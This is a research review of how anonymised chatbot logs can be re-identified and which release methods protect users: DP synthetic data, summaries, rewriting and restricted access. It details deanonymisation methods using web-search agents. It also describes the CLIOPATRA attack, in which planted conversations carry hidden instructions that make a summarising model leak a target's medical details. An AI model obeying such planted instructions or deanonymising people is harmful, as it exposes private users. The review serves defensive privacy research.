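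An attacker can link an anonymous chat log to a name in two main ways. If they have other text by a known person, they can look for anonymous conversations that resemble it. This can work even on dull conversations, as long as the person is consistent. Without such text, they can start from an anonymous conversation and search public sources for someone who fits, but the conversation must contain facts that also appear in those sources.

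### Matching conversations to a known history

Pham and colleagues studied the first route with a chatbot company as the attacker. Some of its customers switch to a service that forwards their messages anonymously, but the company still has their earlier conversations under their own names. Anyone else with a person's named conversations could try the same attack on a published log.

The benchmark contains only what users typed. Pham and colleagues told people apart by the hashed addresses and browser headers in WildChat, and by the GitHub usernames or repository names in SWE-chat. They removed those names from the SWE-chat text, along with file paths and web addresses.

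They then sorted each dataset by date, treating the newest quarter of the conversations as anonymous and the earlier ones as the known history. An embedding model turned each conversation into a vector. The simplest attack gave each anonymous conversation the name attached to the most similar earlier one.

Some people in the newest quarter do not appear in the history, so the attacker also has to decide when to name nobody. Researchers call this an open-set test. The detection and identification rate is the share of known users for whom the attack links at least one conversation to the right person. The false acceptance rate is the share of unknown users for whom it links at least one conversation to anybody. The table gives the results with the false acceptance rate held to 10%.

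| | SWE-chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the benchmark | 146 | 25,357 |
| Conversations in the benchmark | 3,989 | 172,509 |
| Median words from the user per conversation | 58 | 45 |
| Known users in the test | About 30 | About 500 to 1,500 |
| Known users correctly linked at least once | 50–75% | Up to about 10% |
| The same by random guessing | 5% at most | 1% at most |

The WildChat attack did about ten times as well as guessing, but an attacker could not rely on it. If a log held 1,000 known users and 1,000 strangers, the attack would correctly link about 100 of the known users and wrongly name about 100 of the strangers, so at most half of the names it gave would be right. On SWE-chat, correct links would outnumber wrongly named strangers by at least five to one.

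The SWE-chat result is less precise than it looks, because each of the roughly 30 people counts for about three percentage points. If the attack links 15 of 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 67%, and even the lower end is far above guessing.

The attack also works better with a recent history. When Pham and colleagues left a gap between the known and the anonymous conversations, the success rates fell but stayed well above guessing. A longer history didn't always help, because it also brought in more people to confuse with one another. The attack once linked two WildChat conversations written five months apart, out of more than 40,000 candidates.

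### Why programmers were easier to link

The difference between the two datasets has several likely causes. The SWE-chat attack involved far fewer people, with about four times as many training conversations per person. Programmers also tend to work on the same project for weeks, so their later conversations resemble their earlier ones, while WildChat users ask about almost anything.

Counting a person as linked after just one correct link widens the gap further. A quarter of the average user's conversations is about seven in SWE-chat and two in WildChat. If an attack had a 10% chance of linking each conversation independently, it would link at least one for 52% of people with seven conversations and 19% of people with two.

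WildChat's user codes also make the attack look weaker. Someone who changes browser or network gets a new code and is counted as a new person in the benchmark. If the attack then correctly links the new code to the old one, the match counts as a false acceptance.

The results therefore suggest that the risk in chat logs is high for people who often talk to a chatbot about the same work, and much lower for occasional users. In both groups, longer conversations were generally easier to link using embeddings.

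Pham and colleagues then tested three defences. One rewrote every message in a formal style. Another replaced names with placeholders and removed emoji, catchphrases and unusual capitals. The third left the text alone and added a message meant to make the attacker's embedding model get the subject wrong. None reduced the share of linked users by much. A defence has to hide all of a person's conversations to protect them, and the rewriting methods deliberately kept each message's subject. Pham and colleagues note that an attacker who knows what to look for could get round the added message, and deleting this noise would restore the original conversation exactly.

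An attacker with no named history can still try to group conversations by author. Pham and colleagues scored the groupings with a version of F1. The best methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on SWE-chat and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat, while simple baselines scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Deleting user codes therefore makes it harder to combine clues from several conversations, but does not prevent it.

### Searching for the person behind an interview

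Most tests of the second route use the redacted interviews that Anthropic published. Li found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work. An AI agent with web search proposed publications that matched the descriptions and gave its highest confidence rating to seven cases. Li checked these by hand and accepted six. The seventh interview seemed to describe a paper still under review, so it may become identifiable later.

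A matched publication does not always identify the speaker, because a paper can have many authors, but some of the matches were theses, which have only one. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran an agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Ko and colleagues also found six matches among the scientists, but cannot tell whether they are the same six that Li found. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews, including those with creative professionals and the general workforce.

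| Study | Interviews searched | Accepted matches | How the researchers checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 that mentioned published work, out of 125 | 6 | Compared each interview with the publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 that discussed past research, out of 125 | 9 of 11 names | Compared each interview with the academic's profile |
| Ko and colleagues | The scientists' interviews | 6 | Required several clues and public evidence that agreed |
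| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | Repeated the search and required the same person in at least three of four runs |

None of these studies had a list of the true names. The human checkers mostly saw the same evidence as the agent, so they could reject a name that contradicted the interview but could not rule out another person who fitted equally well. Even if the researchers judged every name correctly, nine correct names out of 11 is a precision of 82%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 95%.

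Wen and Li's main method named an individual in 72 interviews, but only 42 of these identifications were consistent when the searches were repeated, which shows that single answers can be unstable. Agreement between runs is still weaker evidence than a match with a known answer, because an agent can repeat the same mistake.

The participants may also have been easier to identify than most chatbot users, because the interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent project from start to finish, and scientific projects usually lead to public papers. Anthropic told Li that it had advised participants to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. But Li points out that the script for the general workforce included a promise that answers would not be "personally attributed", which may have encouraged people to speak freely.

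### Tests with known answers

To measure success properly, Wen and Li created AgentDoxx, a set of 822 invented interviews about real people. They chose people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. A model used facts from those pages to write an interview for each person, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Wen and Li then had models try to name each person, using 15 combinations of models and settings.

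The five best combinations named the right person for 47 to 48% of the interviews, but they also gave many wrong names. For the six strongest combinations with web search, counting only the names they rated as high-confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. Three models could name 15 to 28% of the people without web search, from what they had learned in training.

Masking names did little to prevent identification. Wen and Li ran Presidio on 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person. The models' average success rate fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still named the person in 85% of these interviews. The share for all 822 interviews would be lower, because the sample left out every interview in which all the models had failed.

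These people had public profiles, and the interviews contained facts taken from public pages, so the study's design ensured that a match existed. Wen and Li warn against treating the results as a rate for the general population. Even within this group, the models on average correctly named 51% of professors with high confidence, but only 6% of actors. Professors have indexed publications on narrow subjects, whereas many actors share the same credits.

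Lermen and colleagues ran a similar test on real writing. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. People who link their accounts are not trying to hide, and the researchers say most pseudonymous users would be much harder to identify.

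A larger test examined whether such attacks work beyond small groups. The attacker had a LinkedIn profile and had to find the same person's Hacker News account. At 90% precision, the attack found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Every profile in this test had a matching account, but a real attacker often cannot know whether the person is in the data.

Lermen and colleagues examined that problem with Reddit users whose comments they had split into an earlier and a later profile. They calculate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the attack could still find about 9% of the people with a match at 90% precision. That would require no more than about one false match per million people without a match. The attack may work when matches are this rare, but the researchers tested only about 5,000 people without a match, too few to show it. Even with no false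 matches in that group, the true false-match rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, which would bring precision below 2%.

### Ordinary ChatGPT conversations

Ko and colleagues also tried the second route on conversations people had for their own purposes. They started with 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own group of at most 12 users. A model selected 30 conversations with private content, leaving out those mainly about debugging code or correcting grammar. The researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave all 30 to an agent with web search.

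The agent named one person, who did belong to the group. It arrived at the name by combining an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location, a professional role and events that matched a public career history. For most of the other conversations, it could narrow the author down only to a broad category of people.

This is evidence that the attack can work on everyday conversations, but one success cannot establish a rate. The group's members were also unusual, since researchers often publish their affiliations and career histories. Nobody had recorded which member wrote which session, so the check confirms that the agent found someone in the right group, which would be very unlikely by chance, but not that this person wrote the conversations.

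The agent also read the 30 conversations together without knowing how many people had written them, as it would have to with a log that has no user codes.

Ko and colleagues had more success with old AOL searches. They chose 40 long search histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and confirmed names for ten of them against public records. Because they picked histories rich in clues, the 25% success rate is a poor estimate for typical users.

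### Personal traits that survive anonymisation

An attacker who never finds a writer's name can still learn about the writer. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to infer three traits from the remaining messages.

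| Trait | Model's F1 score | Score for always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age group (four options) | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When the model correctly inferred a person's country or gender, the first 5% of their messages was typically enough. Releasing only a small part of each history would therefore not hide these traits.

The country score probably overstates what a model could infer from a properly masked log. Zaman and Garimella mention removing named entities in their introduction, but in their methods section they describe using the entity software for a separate count of what people disclosed. If city names stayed in the text, the model could have read them. Brazilians were also easy to place because they wrote in Portuguese.

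The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, often because they had asked about technical subjects. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in another country, often the United States or Britain, and did not recognise any of the 59 users aged 45 or over as being that old. These errors give some privacy to people who do not fit the stereotype, but a company or employer might act on the false conclusion.

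More sensitive traits were also partly predictable. For 212 of the Indian volunteers, the model scored 0.71 on religion and 0.52 on voting preference. Most Indians are Hindu, so a model that always gave the most common answer would also do fairly well on religion.

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker who knew harmless facts about a person, such as routine social activities, could also learn from text that software had cleaned. Microsoft's commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in MedQA, a collection of patient descriptions. Traits like age and gender rarely identify anyone on their own, but they can shorten the list of candidates for the other attacks.

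### Whether removing the noise first helps

Nobody has yet shown that removing the fake links from a social graph makes its users easier to re-identify. Zhang and colleagues left that question open in their preprint. They later compared re-identification under two kinds of fake links, but not on the same graph before and after cleaning.

In the authorship tests on word noise, cleaning the text sometimes helped a classifier trained on clean text, but a classifier trained on noisy text gained little or did worse.

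Pham and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker can link conversations to users without first removing the noise. In an extra test, they replaced the words in SWE-chat using a differentially private method with a budget of ε = 100 per word. A judge model rated 53% of the resulting conversations as unusable, and Pham and colleagues call the text completely unintelligible. The attack still linked at least one conversation for about 40 to 50% of known users, at the same 10% false acceptance rate, so the noise ruined the log for researchers without giving users much anonymity. The median conversation has 58 words, which gives a total ε of 5,800 at that budget and makes the formal guarantee practically meaningless too.

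Readable false details worked better against web search. In Wen and Li's sample of 143 interviews, a model used a list of true facts about each person to replace identifying facts with plausible false ones. The attackers' average success rate fell from 75% to 34%, and every attacker failed on 44 of the interviews. A publisher would rarely have such a complete list, so this may be close to the best the method can do.

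Some of the attackers who still succeeded had noticed the contradictions, dismissed the false details as transcription errors, and kept the candidate who fitted everything else. This is a simple form of noise removal, much like the attack on social graphs, but Wen and Li did not measure how much it helped. A direct test would compare attackers who know some details are false with attackers who do not.

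Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, compared how well a model inferred a trait with and without being told how the text had been changed. In patient descriptions from MedQA, they changed words that revealed a person's sex to the opposite form, such as "he" to "she" and "wife" to "husband". A model that did not know about the change gave the true sex an average probability of 25%. When the researchers explained the rule, this rose to 77%.

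The swapped text revealed more than masks in the same places did, even before anyone explained the rule. The model's AUC for telling men from women was 0.74 with masks and 0.18 with swaps, but an attacker who reversed every answer on the swapped text would have reached 0.82. Counting only wrong guesses would have made the swapped text look more private than the masked text.

Undoing the change worked so well because the publisher applied the same rule to every patient. If the publisher had tossed a coin for each patient and swapped the words only on heads, those words would have been equally likely for a man or a woman, and knowing the rule would not have helped. The rest of the description could still reveal the patient's sex, for example by mentioning a pregnancy.

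## Releases that do not depend on hidden noise

Swapping words by coin toss can hide a patient's sex even from readers who know the method. Without relying on hidden noise, publishers of chat logs can also release conversations that a model wrote under differential privacy, publish only summaries, rewrite each conversation until an attacker using web search can no longer identify its author, or let a few people read the logs under supervision.

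### Synthetic conversations with a privacy guarantee

A publisher can withhold the real log and release one written by a language model. The release then contains no real records to separate from fake ones. But Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues warn in *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2026) that a synthetic conversation may still be a near-copy of a real one.

Differential privacy limits how much the synthetic log can depend on any one conversation. Most methods for text use a slightly looser definition, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The calculations below use δ = 1 in 10 million.

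In private fine-tuning, the publisher trains an existing model on the real conversations, with two changes to the usual procedure. Ordinary training takes a random batch of conversations, calculates how to adjust the model to predict each one better, and applies the average adjustment. Private training first shrinks every adjustment that exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise to the total. If a batch has 1,000 conversations, the size limit is 1, and the noise on each of the model's settings has a standard deviation of 1, then one conversation can shift the total for a setting by no more than the noise typically does, while a habit shared by 500 conversations can shift it by up to 500. The model therefore learns common habits and very little about individuals. The publisher repeats this process thousands of times and adds up the privacy loss. The finished model can generate any number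 of conversations without weakening the privacy guarantee.

Ponomareva and colleagues say this method gives the best synthetic text when the publisher has enough data and computing power. It also requires access to the model's internal settings. Bao, Chang and colleagues point out in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) that many of the most capable models don't offer this access.

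Private evolution needs only a model that writes text on request. McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, describe it as a loop:

1. A model writes a set of conversations without seeing any real ones.
2. The model writes several variations of each.
3. The publisher finds the variation closest in meaning to each real conversation and gives it one vote.
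4. The publisher adds random noise to every vote count.
5. The publisher uses the noisy counts to choose which variations to keep, and returns to step 2.

Over *T* rounds, the noise on each count needs a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\frac{2\sqrt{T\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For ten rounds at ε = 1, the noise is about 26 votes, whatever the size of the log. If 1% of conversations are about gardening and all their votes go to one variation, the noise is about a quarter of the true count in a log of 10,000 conversations and less than a thousandth in a log of ten million. At the same ε, the synthetic text can therefore be poor if the log is small and good if it is large.

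McMillan and colleagues show that the usual versions of private evolution can miss whole groups of similar conversations, even when the groups are clearly separate. The problem arises in step 5. Suppose the log has a million conversations and the publisher keeps 1,000 variations, chosen at random in proportion to their votes. A topic with 500 conversations would get half a place on average, so even without noise it has a 61% chance of getting none. Keeping the variations with the most votes can also drop smaller topics. McMillan and colleagues designed a version that avoids this, but their proof covers only groups above a minimum size, which grows with the square root of the number of conversations in the log. For a million conversations, the minimum is at least about 1,000, and other factors raise it further.

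The method also fails if the model never writes anything resembling the real conversations, because there is then nothing suitable to vote for. This could be a particular problem for safety research, since a model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to invent them.

A third approach has the model read real conversations while it writes. In *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025), the model scores each possible next token several times, each time with a different real text in view. The software limits how far each text can shift the scores from those the model would give without it, then averages the results and draws a token. If the limit is 1 and the model reads ten conversations to write a new one of 200 tokens, the total privacy loss is about ε = 9. Reading 100 conversations lowers it to about 0.8, but each token then takes about 100 times the usual computation.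 *InvisibleInk* reports good long texts with less than eight times the usual computation, which at the same limit and length would mean an ε well above 1.

### What the guarantee covers

These guarantees usually protect one conversation. If a person has five conversations in the log, a budget of ε = 1 per conversation allows up to ε = 5 for that person. The average user in LMSYS-Chat-1M has almost five. To protect each person, the publisher can limit how many conversations a person contributes or add more noise.

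An attacker can still test whether a conversation was in the original log, infer an unknown detail about someone, or try to recover a whole record. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) reviews these attacks for synthetic tables. Differential privacy limits all of them when the privacy budget is small. But Ganev and De Cristofaro found that about half of the leading synthetic data vendors rely entirely on similarity tests, which check that synthetic records aren't too close to real ones.

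One such test measures how far each synthetic record is from the nearest real one and takes the fifth percentile of those distances. A log could pass even if four of every 100 synthetic conversations were near-copies of real ones, as long as the other 96 were far enough from any real conversation. The people whose conversations the model had copied would have no protection.

A correct guarantee can also miss data the publisher forgot about. If a company had already trained its chatbot on the same logs without privacy protection, and then used that chatbot to write the synthetic logs, the guarantee would not cover what the chatbot learned earlier. Ponomareva and colleagues advise publishers to check every component of the model for this reason.

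Under differential privacy, a synthetic conversation can still resemble a rare real one. Bao, Chang and colleagues therefore also require that, with high probability, no synthetic text is close in meaning to a real text that has too few others like it. Their method groups similar texts, discards the small groups, and writes new texts from the noisy average of each remaining group. On four collections, the results were about as useful as those of the best existing method that lets one organisation hold all the data.

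A synthetic log also contains replies that no chatbot gave to a real user, so counting faults in those replies is a poor measure of the real chatbot's faults. Researchers can avoid this problem by sending the synthetic user messages to the chatbot and studying its new answers, as Williams and colleagues did with real messages. The results then depend on how well the synthetic messages match what people type.

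### Publishing only summaries

*Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for summarising conversations, now called Anthropic Insights. A small model, instructed to leave out personal details, writes a short description of each conversation. The software groups similar descriptions and drops groups below a minimum size, such as 50 conversations. A larger model then reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary, and another model grades the summary for privacy. Anthropic might then report that many people ask for help with letters to employers about medical leave, without publishing any of the letters.

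In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions run their own studies with the system. The company hired outside testers to audit the pilot's privacy, and the testers could not re-identify anyone.

The minimum group size works much like k-anonymity and shares its weakness of assuming that the other members of a group are real people. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this assumption. The attacker knows a few facts about someone and plants conversations that resemble what that person probably wrote. If the software groups these with the one real conversation, they bring the group up to the minimum size. They also contain hidden instructions that get the summarising model to repeat what the real conversation reveals. Here the attacker injects the fake records, and the publisher needs to detect them.

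Annamalai and colleagues tested this on their own copy of the system, with 1,000 WildChat conversations and 100 invented medical ones as targets. The attacker knew each person's age, sex and one symptom, and had to pick the disease from a list of 47. A model that guessed from those facts alone was right 22% of the time. With the summaries as well, the attack was right 39% of the time when the system ran on Claude models and 81% when it ran on Qwen models. A cautious version, which answered only when a summary contained the evidence, correctly named the disease for 17 of the 100 targets with Claude models and made no wrong guesses.

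The attack gets weaker as the log grows, because the planted conversations end up in the target's group less often. With five known symptoms and Claude models, the cautious version of the attack gave an answer for 26% of targets in a log of 1,000 conversations, 8% in a log of 10,000 and 2% in a log of 100,000. Every answer at the largest size was right, but there were only two, from 100 targets. Anthropic normally analyses millions of conversations, and an attacker would not know whether the target's conversation was among them. The main tests left out the final privacy check, although Annamalai and colleagues found in separate tests that the check missed serious leaks.

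The researchers reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. The researchers argue that the August audit doesn't rule out the attack, because it didn't cover the case where an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, plants conversations before a study. An attacker would probably have to plant many conversations, possibly millions, to succeed against the live system.

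In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a similar system with a formal privacy guarantee. It finds the centres of the groups with a differentially private method, adds noise to each group's size, and skips groups that fall below a threshold. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and gives the model that writes the summary only the most common keywords, not the conversations. The total privacy budget is the sum of the budgets for the centres, sizes and keywords.

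An attacker can't get past this limit by planting conversations. The definition covers any two datasets that differ in one conversation, even if the attacker wrote all the others. Hidden instructions in a planted conversation can affect only that conversation's keywords.

The summaries lose detail. Nurses asking about drug doses and parents asking about children's medicine might produce the same keywords, and a subject with no keyword on the list can't appear in any summary. The noise can also push an empty group over the threshold. The system then gives that group random keywords, so the published summaries may include a topic nobody asked about. The guarantee also covers each conversation separately rather than all of a person's conversations together.

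### Rewriting tested against web search

Researchers who want to read individual conversations need text closer to the original. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes AURA, a rewriting system that first runs a re-identification attack and then uses the result to decide what to change.

A model with web search reads the transcript and lists details that could help identify the speaker, including standard ones such as age and occupation and ones peculiar to that person, such as an unusual research method. A second model then repeatedly rewrites the text until it can no longer infer the listed details. AURA compares this version with the original and blanks out the passages that changed. It generates several ways to fill the blanks, discards those that are still too specific, and picks the one that reveals least. If two are equally safe, it picks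 the one that keeps more of the content.

Li, Wen and Li tested this on 53 of the interviews Anthropic had released. An earlier attack had used web searches to trace each of these to a particular person or a small group. They had three models try to identify the speakers again. To measure how much useful information remained, they listed 4,758 pairs of a fact about a speaker and something that speaker had said, and checked how many pairs a reader could still recover.

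| Treatment | Identified by GPT-5.1 | Identified by GPT-5.4-mini | Identified by Gemini 3 Flash | Pairs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 of 53 | 40 of 53 | 27 of 53 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Earlier method with repeated rewriting | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
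| Word noise, ε = 140 per token | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3% |
| Word noise, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

Attackers identified fewer people and readers recovered more of the content with AURA than with word noise at ε = 140. At ε = 10, the word noise stopped every attack but left nothing for a researcher to use.

Most of AURA's privacy advantage came from searching for details specific to each person. When Li, Wen and Li restricted AURA to a fixed list of eight attributes, the attackers identified between 3 and 14 people, depending on the models.

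These results are not a guarantee. Even an attacker who identified none of the 53 speakers might succeed about 7% of the time on a larger sample of similar interviews. All three attacking models are weaker than today's best, and a publisher can't recall a log after a better model comes out. The interviews were much longer than most chats, and the test treated each one separately. A chat log may hold dozens of conversations from the same person, and Pham and colleagues found that rewriting did little to stop an attacker from linking such conversations.

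The search step is also expensive. Li's attacks on the same interviews cost just under 50 cents each. If the search costs about the same, checking a million conversations would cost almost $500,000 before any rewriting.

### Restricted access and the ChatGPT logs

A publisher can also leave the text mostly intact and control who reads it. The largest known example is the set of 20 million ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had to produce in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other news organisations.

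In May 2025, *The New York Times* first demanded 1.4 billion conversations from OpenAI. In July, the news organisations asked the court for a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million instead. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). She refused to reconsider in December. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, and OpenAI has since complied.

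The conversations are a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI says in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that it ran them through a procedure that removes identifying details and other sensitive information, such as passwords. It did not try to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone, such as a journalist's use of ChatGPT to prepare an article, according to an OpenAI filing quoted in a press report, *OpenAI slams court order*. The chemotherapy message would probably still mention the sister, the illness and the letter to her manager.

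Only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hire may see the conversations. A protective order forbids them from making the data public outside the court process, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop them from copying or printing conversations that aren't directly relevant. These controls make automated re-identification harder, because a reader who can't copy a conversation can't easily give it to an agent with web search, but a reader could still remember a few details and look them up later.

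The courts also counted the size of the sample as a safeguard, because OpenAI stores tens of billions of conversations. Sampling makes any one conversation less likely to be included, but does not protect those that are. If OpenAI had 20 billion conversations, each would have a one-in-1,000 chance of selection, and someone with 1,000 conversations would have a 63% chance that at least one was in the sample.

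With the full sample, both sides could look for rare events. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief of 23 October 2026 in which OpenAI states that its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations. That is 1.2 per million, though with random variation alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.8. OpenAI has an interest in a low number, but it also states that the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates. If the publishers had received only OpenAI's search results, they could not have checked what the search had missed.

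The case is still undecided. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations asked the court in July 2026 to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing search tools. Both sides have also asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. They were still waiting for it at the start of November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

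### What remains of a rare harm

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about mixing two medicines in 12 of a million conversations, each with a different person. The table shows what a safety researcher could expect to find in each kind of release.

| Release | What remains of the 12 conversations |
|---|---|
| Private evolution at ε = 1 | Probably nothing: 12 votes at most, against noise of about 26 |
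| Private fine-tuning at ε = 1 | Probably nothing recognisable |
| Summaries of groups of at least 50 | No summary of their own |
| Private count of a harm defined in advance, at ε = 1 | A number close to 12 |
| Rewriting with AURA | All 12, with perhaps a quarter of the detail missing |
| Restricted access | All 12, except for masked details |

In private fine-tuning, a random batch of 1,000 conversations contains one of the 12 about once in 83 steps, and almost never two. Unlike the effects of a common habit, their effects on the model therefore hardly ever add up within a batch. The extra rule that Bao, Chang and colleagues propose can't distinguish a rare danger from a rare person, so it would suppress the harm by design if it required more than 12 similar texts.

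A summary system would put the 12 conversations into a larger group, perhaps one about medicines in general, and the summary would probably not mention the dangerous advice. Collecting more data would help, because at the same rate a log of about 4.2 million conversations would contain 50 cases, enough to form a group if the software classed them as similar.

The private count does much better because the researcher has already specified what to count. One conversation can change the count by only 1, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. That is less than the random variation in the number of cases, since 12 cases in one sample are compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 21 per million. Protecting people with up to five conversations each would raise the noise's standard deviation to only about 7.

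Researchers can therefore measure a rare harm under differential privacy, but it is hard for them to discover one that nobody has defined. If the privacy budget is strict enough, no method can discover it. With ε = 0.1 per conversation, adding all 12 conversations to a log makes any particular release at most 3.3 times as likely (*e*<sup>1.2</sup>), which is weak evidence that the harm exists.

Counting also requires an accurate classifier. If the software that looks for dangerous advice wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, it adds about 100 false cases to the 12 real ones. Someone would have to read the flagged conversations before the publisher released a count.

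Rewriting keeps all 12 conversations but might remove the detail that led to the dangerous advice. If the chatbot gave that advice only when people mentioned a particular kidney disease, and AURA replaced the disease with "a health condition", a researcher would see the advice but not what triggered it. Replaying the rewritten message might not reproduce the advice either.

A publisher could combine these methods by letting a few researchers read the original logs under supervision and define the harms they find. It could then release private counts of those harms to everyone else, along with invented examples that researchers can test on other models.

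### A test to run before release

A publisher who still wants to add noise can measure how much of the protection depends on readers not finding it. The publisher has the original log and knows every change, so it can run a stronger test than any outsider:

1. Take a large sample of the log and perturb it exactly as planned for the release, keeping a record of every false item.
2. Split the sample by user, so that nobody's conversations appear in both halves. Train the strongest available detector on one half, using the record as labels.
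3. Run it on the other half and report its recall at low false-alarm rates, such as 1% and 0.1%.
4. Remove everything the detector flags.
5. Try to link the cleaned conversations to their authors, and compare the result with the same attack on the original and perturbed versions.

The detectors should include a language model fine-tuned on the labelled examples. In the shopping experiment, a publisher who tested only a model without fine-tuning would have concluded that the fakes were well hidden.

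Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector would wrongly flag about one in 1,000 real conversations, too few to measure the rate reliably. With 10,000 conversations, it would wrongly flag about ten, and the 95% interval would still run from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The publisher should also report false alarms separately for rare subjects, where detectors make more of their mistakes.

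For the last step, the publisher could use the open-set test from Pham and colleagues, with the false acceptance rate held to 10%, and run a web-search agent on a smaller sample. Suppose the attack links 60% of users in the original log, 30% in the perturbed log and 50% in the log cleaned by the detector. The noise cut the linking rate by 30 percentage points and the detector restored 20 of them, so two-thirds of the protection depended on the noise staying hidden.

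The publisher can also use its own record of the false items to remove them all, then rerun the linking attack to see what would happen if detectors became perfect. If the noise consists only of injected conversations, this restores the original log, and the linking rate returns to 60%. If the noise replaced words, perfect detection leaves gaps that a better model might fill, so the original log's rate is still the safer figure to plan for. A publisher who can't accept that rate should choose another kind of release.

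Synthetic logs and summaries have no false items to remove, so they need a different test. The publisher can invent 100 conversations and toss a coin for each to decide whether to add it to the log before processing. Testers then see the release and all 100 conversations, and guess which ones the publisher added. Annamalai and colleagues recommend assuming a stronger attacker than seems practical today, so the publisher should also let the testers plant conversations of their own. If the system protects each conversation with ε = 1, the testers should get no more than about 73 of the 100 right on average. A score of 90 would almost certainly mean that the software does not provide the promised guarantee.
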